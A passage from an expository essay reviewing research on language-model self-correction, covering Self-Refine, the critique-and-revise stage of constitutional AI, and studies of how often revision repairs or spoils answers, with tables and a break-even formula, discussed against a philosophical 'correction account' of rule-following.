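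Madaan and colleagues also read 70 outputs from the mathematics and code-speed tasks, half of them successes and half failures. In 33 percent of the failures, the critique put the error in the wrong place. In another 61 percent, it proposed an unsuitable fix. Only 6 percent failed because the revision didn't follow a good critique. In 33 percent of the successes, the revision worked even though the critique was partly incorrect.

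Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, could write first answers but couldn't use the loop to revise them. Even with correct feedback in the prompt, it often repeated its answer or invented a conversation. This repetition is a problem for the correction account, under which a repeated answer counts as settled even if Vicuna kept it only because it couldn't follow the request to revise.

Researchers still use Self-Refine as a baseline for newer methods. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) runs it on mathematics for up to ten rounds, with generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that prompts with task-specific information can inflate the results. The 2023 figures come from prompts full of such information and from models now more than three years old, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

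### The critique stage of constitutional AI

Self-Refine improves an answer while the user waits for it. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, had already used a similar loop to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. Human guidance about harm would instead come from a short list of written principles (the constitution) and a few worked examples.

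"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" describes a pipeline that started with a model Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so the model tended to go along with harmful requests. The pipeline used 182,831 prompts meant to draw out bad answers. People wrote 42,496 of these while trying to bait a model, and a language model generated the rest.

The constitution for this stage had 16 principles, each with a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision. Many are slightly reworded requests to check whether the answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. Others are more specific, such as checking whether the answer contains anything inappropriate for young children, or whether it is what a sensitive friend or therapist might say. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

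For each prompt, the pipeline sampled an answer and drew one of the 16 principles at random. The model wrote a critique in response to the first half of the principle and a revision in response to the second half. The pipeline then put the revised answer after the original request, in place of the first answer, and drew a principle for the next round. It always ran four rounds. The model had no record of the previous rounds, whereas in Self-Refine the model could see all of them. Because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, the researchers added examples of both to the prompt.

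Bai and colleagues illustrate one round with a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model first agrees to help and recommends an app (which doesn't exist). The first half of the principle is an instruction to identify specific ways in which this answer is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model's critique is that entering someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The second half is an instruction to remove all such content. In its revised answer, the model advises strongly against hacking the wifi, mentions the neighbour's privacy, and warns of legal trouble.

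After the last round, Anthropic fine-tuned (further trained) a model on the revised answers. A reinforcement learning stage followed, in which a model compared pairs of answers under similar principles.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of revision by scoring the answers with a preference model, a separate model that Anthropic had trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. In the samples the researchers read, the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later revisions made only minor improvements. They caution that the preference model is less reliable at high scores, so the rise over the later rounds is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The number of principles in the constitution made no significant difference to harmlessness.

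Bai and colleagues then asked for revisions directly, without critiques. This made small models' revisions worse but made no noticeable difference for large models. The 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers. The researchers kept the critiques anyway because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a revision is much the same with or without a critique, it's hard to tell whether the critique affected it.

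This result seems to conflict with Self-Refine, where ChatGPT couldn't reverse sentiment at all without feedback. The revision prompts may explain the difference. Each of Anthropic's revision prompts specifies what to remove or how the new answer should read, so it already contains much of what a critique would add.

Other researchers have changed this stage in ways that affect what the critique is for. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), which used Llama 3-8B, describes drawing a principle before the critique and again before the revision. If these are separate draws, a model could critique one kind of harm and then revise its answer to avoid another. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), most of the models had the role of a helpful assistant for the first answer and the revision, but the role of an "ethical evaluator" for the critique. The persona results in *EigenBench*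 suggest that changing a model's role like this can greatly affect its output.

The choice of written rule also matters when nobody trains the model afterwards. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran up to four rounds of constitutional critique and revision at the time of answering, and compared the results with critique and revision under legal norms. Two language models acting as judges passed the legal version more often, whichever model did the revising. The legal norms therefore led to safer answers by the judges' standard, but this doesn't show which rule the revising models followed in either case.

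### How Anthropic uses its constitution in 2026

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It replaces the list of separate principles with a long explanation of the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. Anthropic says it uses the document at various stages of training and that its approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023, when it began training Claude models with constitutional AI.

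Claude uses the constitution to write training material for future models, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether Claude still produces the responses by criticising and revising earlier ones. Fortune (2026) reported that it does, but that is the magazine's own description of the method.

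In May 2026, Anthropic described training Claude on documents that agree with Claude's constitution and on chats that demonstrate the responses it calls for. Anthropic found that demonstrating good behaviour was often not enough. Teaching the principles behind it could work better, and doing both worked best. Anthropic also reported on its Alignment Science blog that documents about the constitution improved the model's behaviour even in tests that looked nothing like the training material.

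It seems best to treat the four-round pipeline as a method from 2022 that may or may not still be used in some form. If Claude learns from explanations of the principles as well as from revised answers, those answers are only part of what shapes its behaviour.

### Noticing and withdrawing

Astral Codex Ten's *Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the 2022 method, compares the critique to a person asking whether something they did fits their principles, and sometimes deciding that it doesn't and apologising. That comparison is about morality, but a similar one shows how the steps of the loop correspond to the correction account.

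The model's first answer corresponds to Smith's 28, the critique to her noticing the missing 1, and the revision to her replacing 28 with 38. If the model would keep the revised answer when asked to check it again, that answer corresponds to her settled one.

The match is rather loose in practice. Bai and colleagues give a four-round example that starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model's first answer offers some tips. The model then writes in its first critique that the answer gives practical help with a crime, and its revision advises against stealing and suggests food banks. The example is much like Smith and the missing 1 up to this point.

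In the second critique, the model writes that the response is "perfect". The pipeline requires a revision anyway, so the model makes a few small changes, such as replacing "against the law" with "illegal". In the third critique, it writes that the answer should also point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. In the fourth, it writes that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggests that a child is asking. The final answer says that stealing is wrong but no longer mentions the law.

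The pipeline returns this last answer because it has run four rounds. We don't know whether the model would keep it in a fifth, so we can't call it settled. Self-Refine comes closer to a settled answer when it stops because the critique finds nothing more to improve, since the model has then reviewed its answer and left it unchanged. For some tasks, though, Self-Refine returns the version that the model scored highest, which may not be the latest. A revision can score lower than the version before it, as in one acronym example where four successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. For conversations, Self-Refine also picked the highest-scoring version, but it excluded the first answer, however good it was.

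A revision may also respond to a new instruction rather than correct a mistake. Smith is already trying to add when she writes 28, but the wifi model gave its first answer before it had received the principle, and Anthropic had trained it to be helpful. Suppose that Smith writes 38, and a teacher then asks for the answer in Roman numerals. She replaces 38 with XXXVIII without withdrawing 38 as a mistake. The model's revision could be similar, in which case it would not meet the condition that a correction must come from the speaker's own standard, even though the same model wrote the first answer, the critique and the revision.

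A defender of the correction account could reply that the model already had the standard and the principle only prompted the model to apply it. Some evidence suggests that models can recognise harm when asked to look for it. Bai and colleagues report that models picked the better of two answers well over 90 percent of the time on an earlier set of 221 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the ability to apply a standard on request doesn't show that a model was already trying to meet it, just as the ability to write Roman numerals doesn't show that Smith was trying to write them.

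Even if the principle expresses the model's own standard, the model still has to apply it. The principle requires the model to look for illegal content, but it doesn't determine what counts as illegal. When the model writes a critique, it applies the principle to a case, just as Smith applies the rule of addition when she checks a sum. The model can therefore make the same kind of mistake in the critique as in the first answer.

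Suppose a model applies "illegal" in the usual way except when a neighbour's wifi is involved. It explains how to get into the wifi, and when prompted to identify anything illegal in its answer, it identifies nothing. We would say it has made the same mistake twice. But the correction account implies that it has made no mistake, because revision leaves its answer unchanged. On that account, the model's rule permits hacking the neighbour's wifi.

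A mistaken critique can also lead the model to revise an answer that was fine. Under the account that revised answers define the rule, the original answer then counts as the slip, unless the model would restore it on further review.

A pipeline could include a step in which the model checks its critique before revising. This check might well catch some errors, such as the false claim that the grocery answer didn't mention the law. But the model would need another prompt defining a correct critique, and it would have to apply that prompt too. Kripke's adder faced the same problem when she tried to explain "plus" in terms of "count".

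## How often revision repairs answers and how often it spoils them

Self-Refine left GSM8K scores almost unchanged. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found that asking a model to review its answers could lower those scores. Their paper appeared at ICLR in 2024, and later work on self-correction often takes it as a starting point.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-70B on questions from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts). Each model went through the critique-and-revise loop at most twice. The researchers ran GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K and CommonSenseQA tests, but gave the other models only 200 questions from each to save money. The HotpotQA test used 100 questions.

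The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to decide which answers a model would revise.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
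| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2-70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Without the answer key, every score was lower after two rounds than at the start. Some of the drops could be chance, such as GPT-4-Turbo's drop of three questions out of 200 on GSM8K. Llama-2's drop of 51 questions is much harder to explain that way.

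GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved after one review, so it must have abandoned about half of its right answers or more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look somewhat relevant, and that asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

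### Answer keys and majority votes

Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, and Huang and colleagues also got gains when they used the answer key to have models revise only wrong answers. Revision therefore couldn't spoil a right answer. The key also gave the model a hint, since a request to revise meant that its answer was wrong.

That hint helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so someone who guessed at random among the options not yet rejected would fix a quarter of the wrong answers in the first round and a third of the remainder in the second, or half in total. GPT-3.5 fixed about 57 percent, while GPT-4 fixed only about 19 percent, perhaps because it often repeated its answer. Guessing doesn't help on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 fixed about 35 percent, so the model does seem able to correct some of its arithmetic when given the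 hint.

A review also takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to ask the original question again. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, not for a model reviewing its own work. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered each GSM8K problem, read one another's answers and answered again. The researchers compared this with collecting the same number of separate answers and taking the most common one. A single answer was right 76.7 percent of the time. Debate scored 83.2 percent with six answers and 83.0 percent with nine, while voting scored 85.3 and 88.2 percent.

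A rough comparison between self-review and voting is possible, although that experiment didn't test them against each other. GPT-3.5 scored 75.1 percent after one round of review, which takes three calls. A vote among three answers scored 82.5 percent, though with an earlier version of the model and different prompts.

The vote also helps to separate random slips from mistakes like Smith's. Voting among nine answers removed about half of GPT-3.5's errors. For many of those, the right number was probably the model's most likely answer, so a dispositionalist could call the errors noise. The other half remained after the vote and are harder to dismiss as noise. Voting tests stability in Warren's sense, over repeated attempts from scratch, and involves no second-order disposition.

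Huang and colleagues also reran a task where Self-Refine had done well, writing text that contains 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't clearly require all of the words, while the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. When they stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first attempts covered 81.8 percent of the words, and revision lowered the figure to 75.1 percent. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have come from giving the model a clearer instruction, rather than from the model correcting mistakes under the instruction it already had.

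### Harm, recovery and the break-even point

In a 2026 audit, Zhang counts the right answers that models gave up when they revised, a number that accuracy before and after revision doesn't show. The audit includes Llama-3.1-8B's 44 abandoned answers and covers 29 models that anyone can download and run (open-weight models). The models answered the GSM8K problems, 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ) and 2,246 questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). A few combinations of model and task are missing, which leaves 82.

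Each question has one of four outcomes:

- **Preserved:** the first answer is right and so is the revised one.
- **Spoiled:** the first answer is right and the revised one is wrong.
- **Repaired:** the first answer is wrong and the revised one is right.
- **Still wrong:** both answers are wrong.

"Right" and "wrong" refer here to the task standard, not to the model's own rule.

The *harm rate* is the share of initially right answers that revision spoils, and the *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that it repairs:

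harm rate = spoiled / (preserved + spoiled)

recovery rate = repaired / (repaired + still wrong)

Call the initial accuracy A, the harm rate h and the recovery rate r. A share A of the questions started out right, and revision spoils a fraction h of those. A share 1 − A started out wrong, and revision repairs a fraction r of those. So

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × h

Zhang gives this formula, and a little algebra turns it into a threshold. Revision makes no difference to accuracy when the two terms are equal:

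(1 − A) × r = A × h

r = A × (r + h)

A = r / (r + h)

This is the *break-even accuracy*. A model that starts below it gains from revision, and a model that starts above it loses.

Llama-3.1-8B started with 230 right answers on GSM8K and 1,089 wrong ones.

h = 44 / 230 = 19.1%

r = 381 / 1,089 = 35.0%

break-even = 35.0 / (35.0 + 19.1) ≈ 65%

Its initial accuracy was 17.4 percent, far below that, and it gained 25.5 points.

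Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the same family, started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones on BoolQ. Revision spoiled 159 of the right answers and repaired 122 of the wrong ones.

h = 159 / 2,921 = 5.4%

r = 122 / 349 = 35.0%

break-even = 35.0 / (35.0 + 5.4) ≈ 87%

The larger model started at 89.3 percent accuracy, just above the threshold, and lost 1.1 points after revision. Its recovery rate was the same as the smaller model's, and its harm rate was less than a third as high. Its accuracy still fell because it had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

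Zhang gives the same counts for four other pairs. The break-even figures in the table are arithmetic from those counts.

| Model | Task | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | +1.7 |
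| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 92% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 3.4% | 26.5% | 89% | +7.3 |

These six are more favourable than the audit as a whole. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 pairs: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The changes ranged from a rise from 56.1 to 83.7 percent for Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause to a fall from 91.4 to 30.5 percent for Devstral-2-123B on BoolQ. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the Devstral result suggests either that the model reversed most of its answers when asked to review them or that the scoring software couldn't read many of the revised ones. In a separate experiment on BoolQ, the wording of the request also affected how often revision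 spoiled right answers compared with how often it repaired wrong ones.

The four outcomes still don't show every change. In a GSM8K run with matching scores, Llama-3.1-8B chose to change its answer 731 times. Only 425 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so roughly 300 of the changes seem to have replaced one wrong number with another. These changes don't affect accuracy, but the correction account still has to cover them, because in each case the model gave an answer and then didn't keep it.

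### What happens over many rounds

The break-even formula also appears in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, where it has a different use. They assume that the harm and recovery rates stay the same in every round. If B is r / (r + h), then

accuracy after t rounds = B − (1 − h − r)ᵗ × (B − A)

With each round, the second term shrinks and accuracy approaches B, regardless of the initial accuracy. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict the next few. They report that the predictions closely matched five actual rounds across eight models and eight datasets, though they acknowledge that self-correction may be much more complicated than their theory.

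Under the formula, with the rates from Zhang's audit, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy would rise from 17 percent to 43, then 55, then 60, and level off near 65. At 65 percent accuracy and a harm rate of 19.1 percent, each round of revision would still spoil about 160 of the 1,319 answers and repair about 160 others. So accuracy can stay flat while the model keeps replacing its answers indefinitely. Some questions are probably much easier to keep right than others, in which case the turnover would be smaller. Finding settled answers requires following individual questions from round to round.

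### How much weight the audit can bear

Llama-3.1-8B's initial accuracy of 17.4 percent is suspiciously low, since *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.6 percent for the same model on a sample of GSM8K problems. Zhang doesn't explain the low score. Many other models in the audit also did badly on GSM8K (Gemma-3-27B got 21 percent), whereas models trained to write out long reasoning mostly did well. Perhaps the ordinary models had little room to write out their reasoning.

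In the first worked case, if Llama-3.1-8B had started at 81.6 percent with the same two rates, revision would have lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. But the rates would probably have been different too. Some of the 381 repairs may be problems the model could already solve but needed a second chance to work through. The rates of 17.4 and 25.5 percent therefore describe one set-up, not the model's general ability to do arithmetic or correct it.

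A pipeline's rule for accepting revisions can also make answers appear stable. Olmo-3-7B got the same 533 GSM8K problems right before and after revision. In that run, the model had to state whether it was keeping or changing its answer, and the software kept the first answer by default. The software applied this default to 432 problems, so those answers survived because of the default, not because the model had reviewed and endorsed them.

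Zhang acknowledges other weaknesses. The audit covers three benchmarks, leaves out the commercial frontier models, and doesn't use the same prompts and length limits throughout. Only two of the GSM8K results had complete records to check. For Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, one summary shows accuracy falling from about 35 percent to 8, and another shows it rising slightly to 36. Zhang could not establish how the two summaries are related. The margins of error also don't account for variation from the choice of run and prompt. The audit is good evidence that harm and recovery vary a lot and that a net gain can hide considerable harm, but it's weaker evidence for any particular rate.

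Zhang's main practical question is whether a system can tell in advance when to revise. Zhang trained a small program, called a gate, to decide this from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, 80.8 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were right. Revising all of them lowered accuracy to 72.3 percent, while revising only when the gate allowed it raised accuracy to 86.0 percent. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, the gate left accuracy at 56.1 percent and missed the whole 28-point gain available from revision.

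Such a gate learns from examples marked with the answer key, so it picks out the revisions that are likely to meet the task standard. A defender of the correction account can't use it to decide which revisions count, because the defender needs a way to find the model's rule that doesn't depend on that standard.

### Tasks on which revision works

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)" holds if A and C are both true. With many variables and clauses, finding such an assignment can take a very long time, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

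In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 234 of these formulas to five models, then asked each model to check its own assignment without giving it any new facts about the formula. All five models improved. Mistral Large went from 34.6 to 65.0 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6 to 93.6, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97 to 100.

The same researchers also used 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Accuracy again rose for all five models, but only two of the rises were statistically significant. Stav and colleagues report each outcome as a share of all questions, so the rates in this table were converted from those shares.

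| Model | SAT: harm | SAT: recovery | Last Exam: harm | Last Exam: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% |

(Gemini Pro was version 3 for SAT and version 2.5 for the exam, and its perfect recovery rate rests on about seven formulas.)

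Accuracy rose on both tasks, but the rates at which revision repaired and spoiled answers were very different. Claude Haiku 4.5 began the exam with 22 right answers. Revision spoiled 17 of them and repaired 22 wrong ones, so the model finished with 27. This looks more like guessing again than like correcting mistakes. The score rose because the model had few right answers to lose. It started at 11 percent accuracy, below its break-even accuracy of about 14 percent.

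On SAT, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept all 177 of its correct assignments. If the review had been just another attempt with the same 76 percent chance of success on each formula, the model would have lost around 40 of them. Formulas vary in difficulty, so a real second attempt would lose fewer, but losing none suggests that the model was checking its answers. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote or any other use of the extra calls, so it's less clear how much of the recovery came from checking and how much from trying again.

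Stav and colleagues also looked at 23 kinds of problem from a reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Two other language models rated how easy each kind is to verify and how much reasoning it needs. Revision tended to help more on problems rated easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65) and on those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Accuracy rose by 16 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and fell by 4 points on film recommendations. Initial accuracy had almost no correlation with the gain, so low starting accuracy doesn't explain this pattern. However, the ratings come from language models, and Stav and colleagues treat the result as indicative.

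This fits one of the conditions on corrections, that a change must respond to a mistake one can describe without mentioning the speaker's rule. A clause that doesn't hold is such a mistake, and so is a missing 1. Film recommendations have no similar mistakes to look for. In the word game Codenames, where many clues are acceptable, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 99 percent of its clues on review, and its score fell.

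### Better results from the same kind of loop

Tie and colleagues built a benchmark, CorrectBench, to compare self-correction methods across several models. Some of their results are much more favourable to self-correction than those of Huang and colleagues. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5 to 91.7 percent on GSM8K, from 75.1 to 81.8 percent on the harder problems in MATH, and from 18.6 to 40.7 percent on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

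The effect of revision seems to depend on the method. Huang and colleagues adapted their prompts for GSM8K and CommonSenseQA from a method called RCI. In CorrectBench, RCI raised GSM8K accuracy by only half a point and lowered CommonSenseQA accuracy by almost 4 points, so the two papers don't conflict much on that method. Another method, Reflexion, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 19 points when the models had no outside tools.

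The gain from revision also depends on how good the first answers are. On GSM8K, a prompt to work step by step brought accuracy to 92.0 percent without any revision, slightly above Self-Refine. Poor prompting can't explain all the gains, because the same prompt lowered accuracy on MATH. On GPQA, where questions normally have four options, the average first-answer accuracy of 18.6 percent is worse than guessing, so some of the 22-point gain may reflect first answers that were badly prompted or badly scored.

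Tie and colleagues also measured harm and recovery for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but called them by different names. They used Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to test its answer and then answers them. The break-even column is again calculated from the reported figures.

| Task | Initial accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 8.1% | 31.6% | 80% |
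| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 82% |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 6.7% | 52.1% | 89% |

On AQUA and HotpotQA, the model's initial accuracy was almost exactly at its break-even point. At these rates, revision would repair about as many answers as it spoiled, dozens of each in every thousand, so accuracy would hardly change. Only on GPQA could revision raise accuracy by much. The repair and spoiling rates are fairly similar across the three tasks, so most of the difference comes from how often the model was right at first.

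CorrectBench's main tests use small samples of roughly 100 questions per task. The main results have no error bars, and some figures in the paper's text don't match its table. The results show that intrinsic self-correction can raise accuracy, but they can't support fine comparisons between methods.

### Models trained to reason

Some newer models write a long stretch of working before they answer, and developers train them to do it well. Tie and colleagues found that revision improved these models' answers only marginally, and they suggest that the models already correct themselves while working. If so, the answer researchers record as the first comes after some revision, and it may not correspond to Smith's unchecked 28.

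Zhang's audit includes eight reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4 families. Revision improved the scores of seven of them on GSM8K, by about 0.5 to 6.5 points, but lowered the scores of all eight on BoolQ. So reasoning training doesn't make a further review reliably useful or reliably harmful. Length limits complicate the GSM8K results, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached the limit in 650 of its 1,319 first attempts and the software then prompted it for an answer anyway. For those problems, the revision may have finished a calculation that the first attempt was cut off from completing.

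None of these studies measured the leading models of autumn 2026. The most capable model they cover is probably Gemini 3 Pro Preview. On the open-ended problems in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it spoiled about 0.5 percent of its right answers and repaired about 9 percent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 80.9 to 82.3 percent. If a stronger model started at 97 percent and repaired 35 percent of its wrong answers, the formula implies that revision would lower its accuracy unless it spoiled less than about 1.1 percent of its right answers.

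## Whether a revision responds to a mistake the model has found

Harm and recovery rates don't show why an answer changed, and the correction account depends on the reason. Smith replaces 28 with 38 because she notices the missing 1. If she had instead added the numbers again without looking at her first attempt and happened to get 38, that alone wouldn't make the second answer a correction of the first.

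A language model's revised answer could come about in the same way. At temperatures above zero, a model can give different answers to the same question, so asking it to review its answer might do little more than give it another try.

### What a second draw would look like

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time, and that a review is another draw from the same distribution, so the first answer has no influence on the second. In 1,000 runs, about 800 first answers are right, and the review replaces about 160 of them with wrong ones. The other 200 are wrong, and the review corrects about 160. The recovery rate is then 80 percent and the harm rate only 20 percent, which makes the model appear to be good at telling wrong answers from right ones even though it is only answering again.

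Both numbers are 160 because a right answer followed by a wrong one is as likely as the reverse. If p is the chance of a right answer, the first has probability p × (1 − p) and the second (1 − p) × p. These are equal for every question, however hard, so across a benchmark a second draw should repair about as many answers as it spoils. Claude Haiku 4.5's results on Humanity's Last Exam are nearly balanced, with 22 repaired and 17 spoiled. Llama-3.1-8B repaired 381 GSM8K answers and spoiled 44, so its revisions can't have been draws from the same distribution.

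But the revised answers could have been draws from a better distribution. If the review prompt leads to a right answer with probability q, accuracy changes by the average of q − p, even if the model ignores its first answer completely. A review prompt that gave Llama more room to write out its working would produce the same lopsided counts.

It's more informative to look at which answers a model keeps and compare this with how often a fresh attempt would produce the same answer.

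| If the revision is | Right answers survive | Wrong answers survive |
|---|---|---|
| a second draw | as often as a fresh attempt would give them | as often as a fresh attempt would give them |
| mostly copying | more often | more often |
| a response to mistakes the model finds | more often | less often |

Copying is a real possibility because the review prompt contains the first answer, and Vicuna-13B often repeated its answers in Self-Refine.

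### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, separates three abilities that a revision might involve: detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the first wrong step, and producing a correct solution. Li gave DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Haiku 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems each, and collected the 346 solutions that were wrong by the task standard. In separate prompts, Li then asked each model to judge whether its solution was correct, to check and correct it, and to correct it with a hint about where the error was. Li also tested a version with up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

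| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected without hint | Corrected with hint | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% | 60.8% |

Claude-3-Haiku detected 15 of its wrong solutions but corrected 43, so at least 28 of the corrections were to solutions it had judged correct. The judging and correcting prompts were separate, so it may have detected some of those errors only when it had to check each step. Li suggests that some models correct errors by accident when they solve the problem again, which would make these revisions second draws. GPT-3.5-Turbo, by contrast, detected 137 wrong solutions and corrected 45, so it left at least 92 solutions wrong after judging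 them incorrect.

The detection figures are hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on incorrect solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 82 percent could reflect an ability to detect errors or a tendency to call solutions incorrect, and we would need its verdicts on correct solutions to tell which.

Li emphasises that the strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, had the lowest correction rate, 16.7 percent against 26.8 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and attributes this to stronger models making "deeper" errors. But DeepSeek-Chat's rate comes from 5 corrections out of 30, and 3 more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The evidence about depth is also weak, because the models classified their own errors. Even if the difference is real, a second draw could explain it, because a model that fails only on the problems that are hardest for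 it will probably fail on them again.

Hints about an error's location clearly seem to have hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo, which went from 45 corrections to 26, and Claude-3-Haiku, which went from 43 to 19. Li concludes that the hints hurt every model, but DeepSeek-Chat improved from 5 to 8 in Li's table. With only 30 errors, that change is too small to show that hints help, and it doesn't show that they hurt.

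### Starting again from the wrong step

An earlier paper seems to contradict Li. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, concluded that models are bad at finding mistakes but can correct a mistake once they know where it is. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except in one task, where software did. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding that step, succeeded only 53 percent of the time.

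Tyen and colleagues then used the marked locations to correct the solutions. Their program deleted the wrong step and everything after it, and had PaLM 2 write that step again at a temperature of 1. PaLM 2 had up to eight attempts to write a step that differed from the original, and then it finished the solution. Depending on the task, this repaired 18 to 44 percent of the wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step instead repaired 5 to 22 percent.

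Tyen and colleagues' hints gave the true locations of mistakes, whereas Li's models had to rely on their own guesses, and a wrong guess could direct a model to a correct step. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) gives some reason to expect wrong guesses, since it reports that models have trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when they can see the reference solution.

The prompts also differed. Li's correction prompt included the whole faulty solution, which the model could copy. PaLM 2's prompt contained only the steps before the mistake, with no criticism and no indication that the model had made a mistake. The program used the mistake's location to decide where to cut the solution, and the model sampled a new continuation from there. If someone tore off the part of Smith's page with the missing 1 and asked her to carry on from what was left, she might well reach 38,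 but she would not have withdrawn her earlier 28.

So the two results can both be true. PaLM 2 could often continue correctly from a good starting point, and Li's models often failed to use their own guesses about a faulty solution. Separating the two explanations would require giving a model the true location of the mistake while leaving the faulty step in view, which neither experiment did. The random restarts show that the location matters, but they can't show that the model recognised a mistake, because it didn't see the step it was replacing in either condition.

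### Right answers and good explanations

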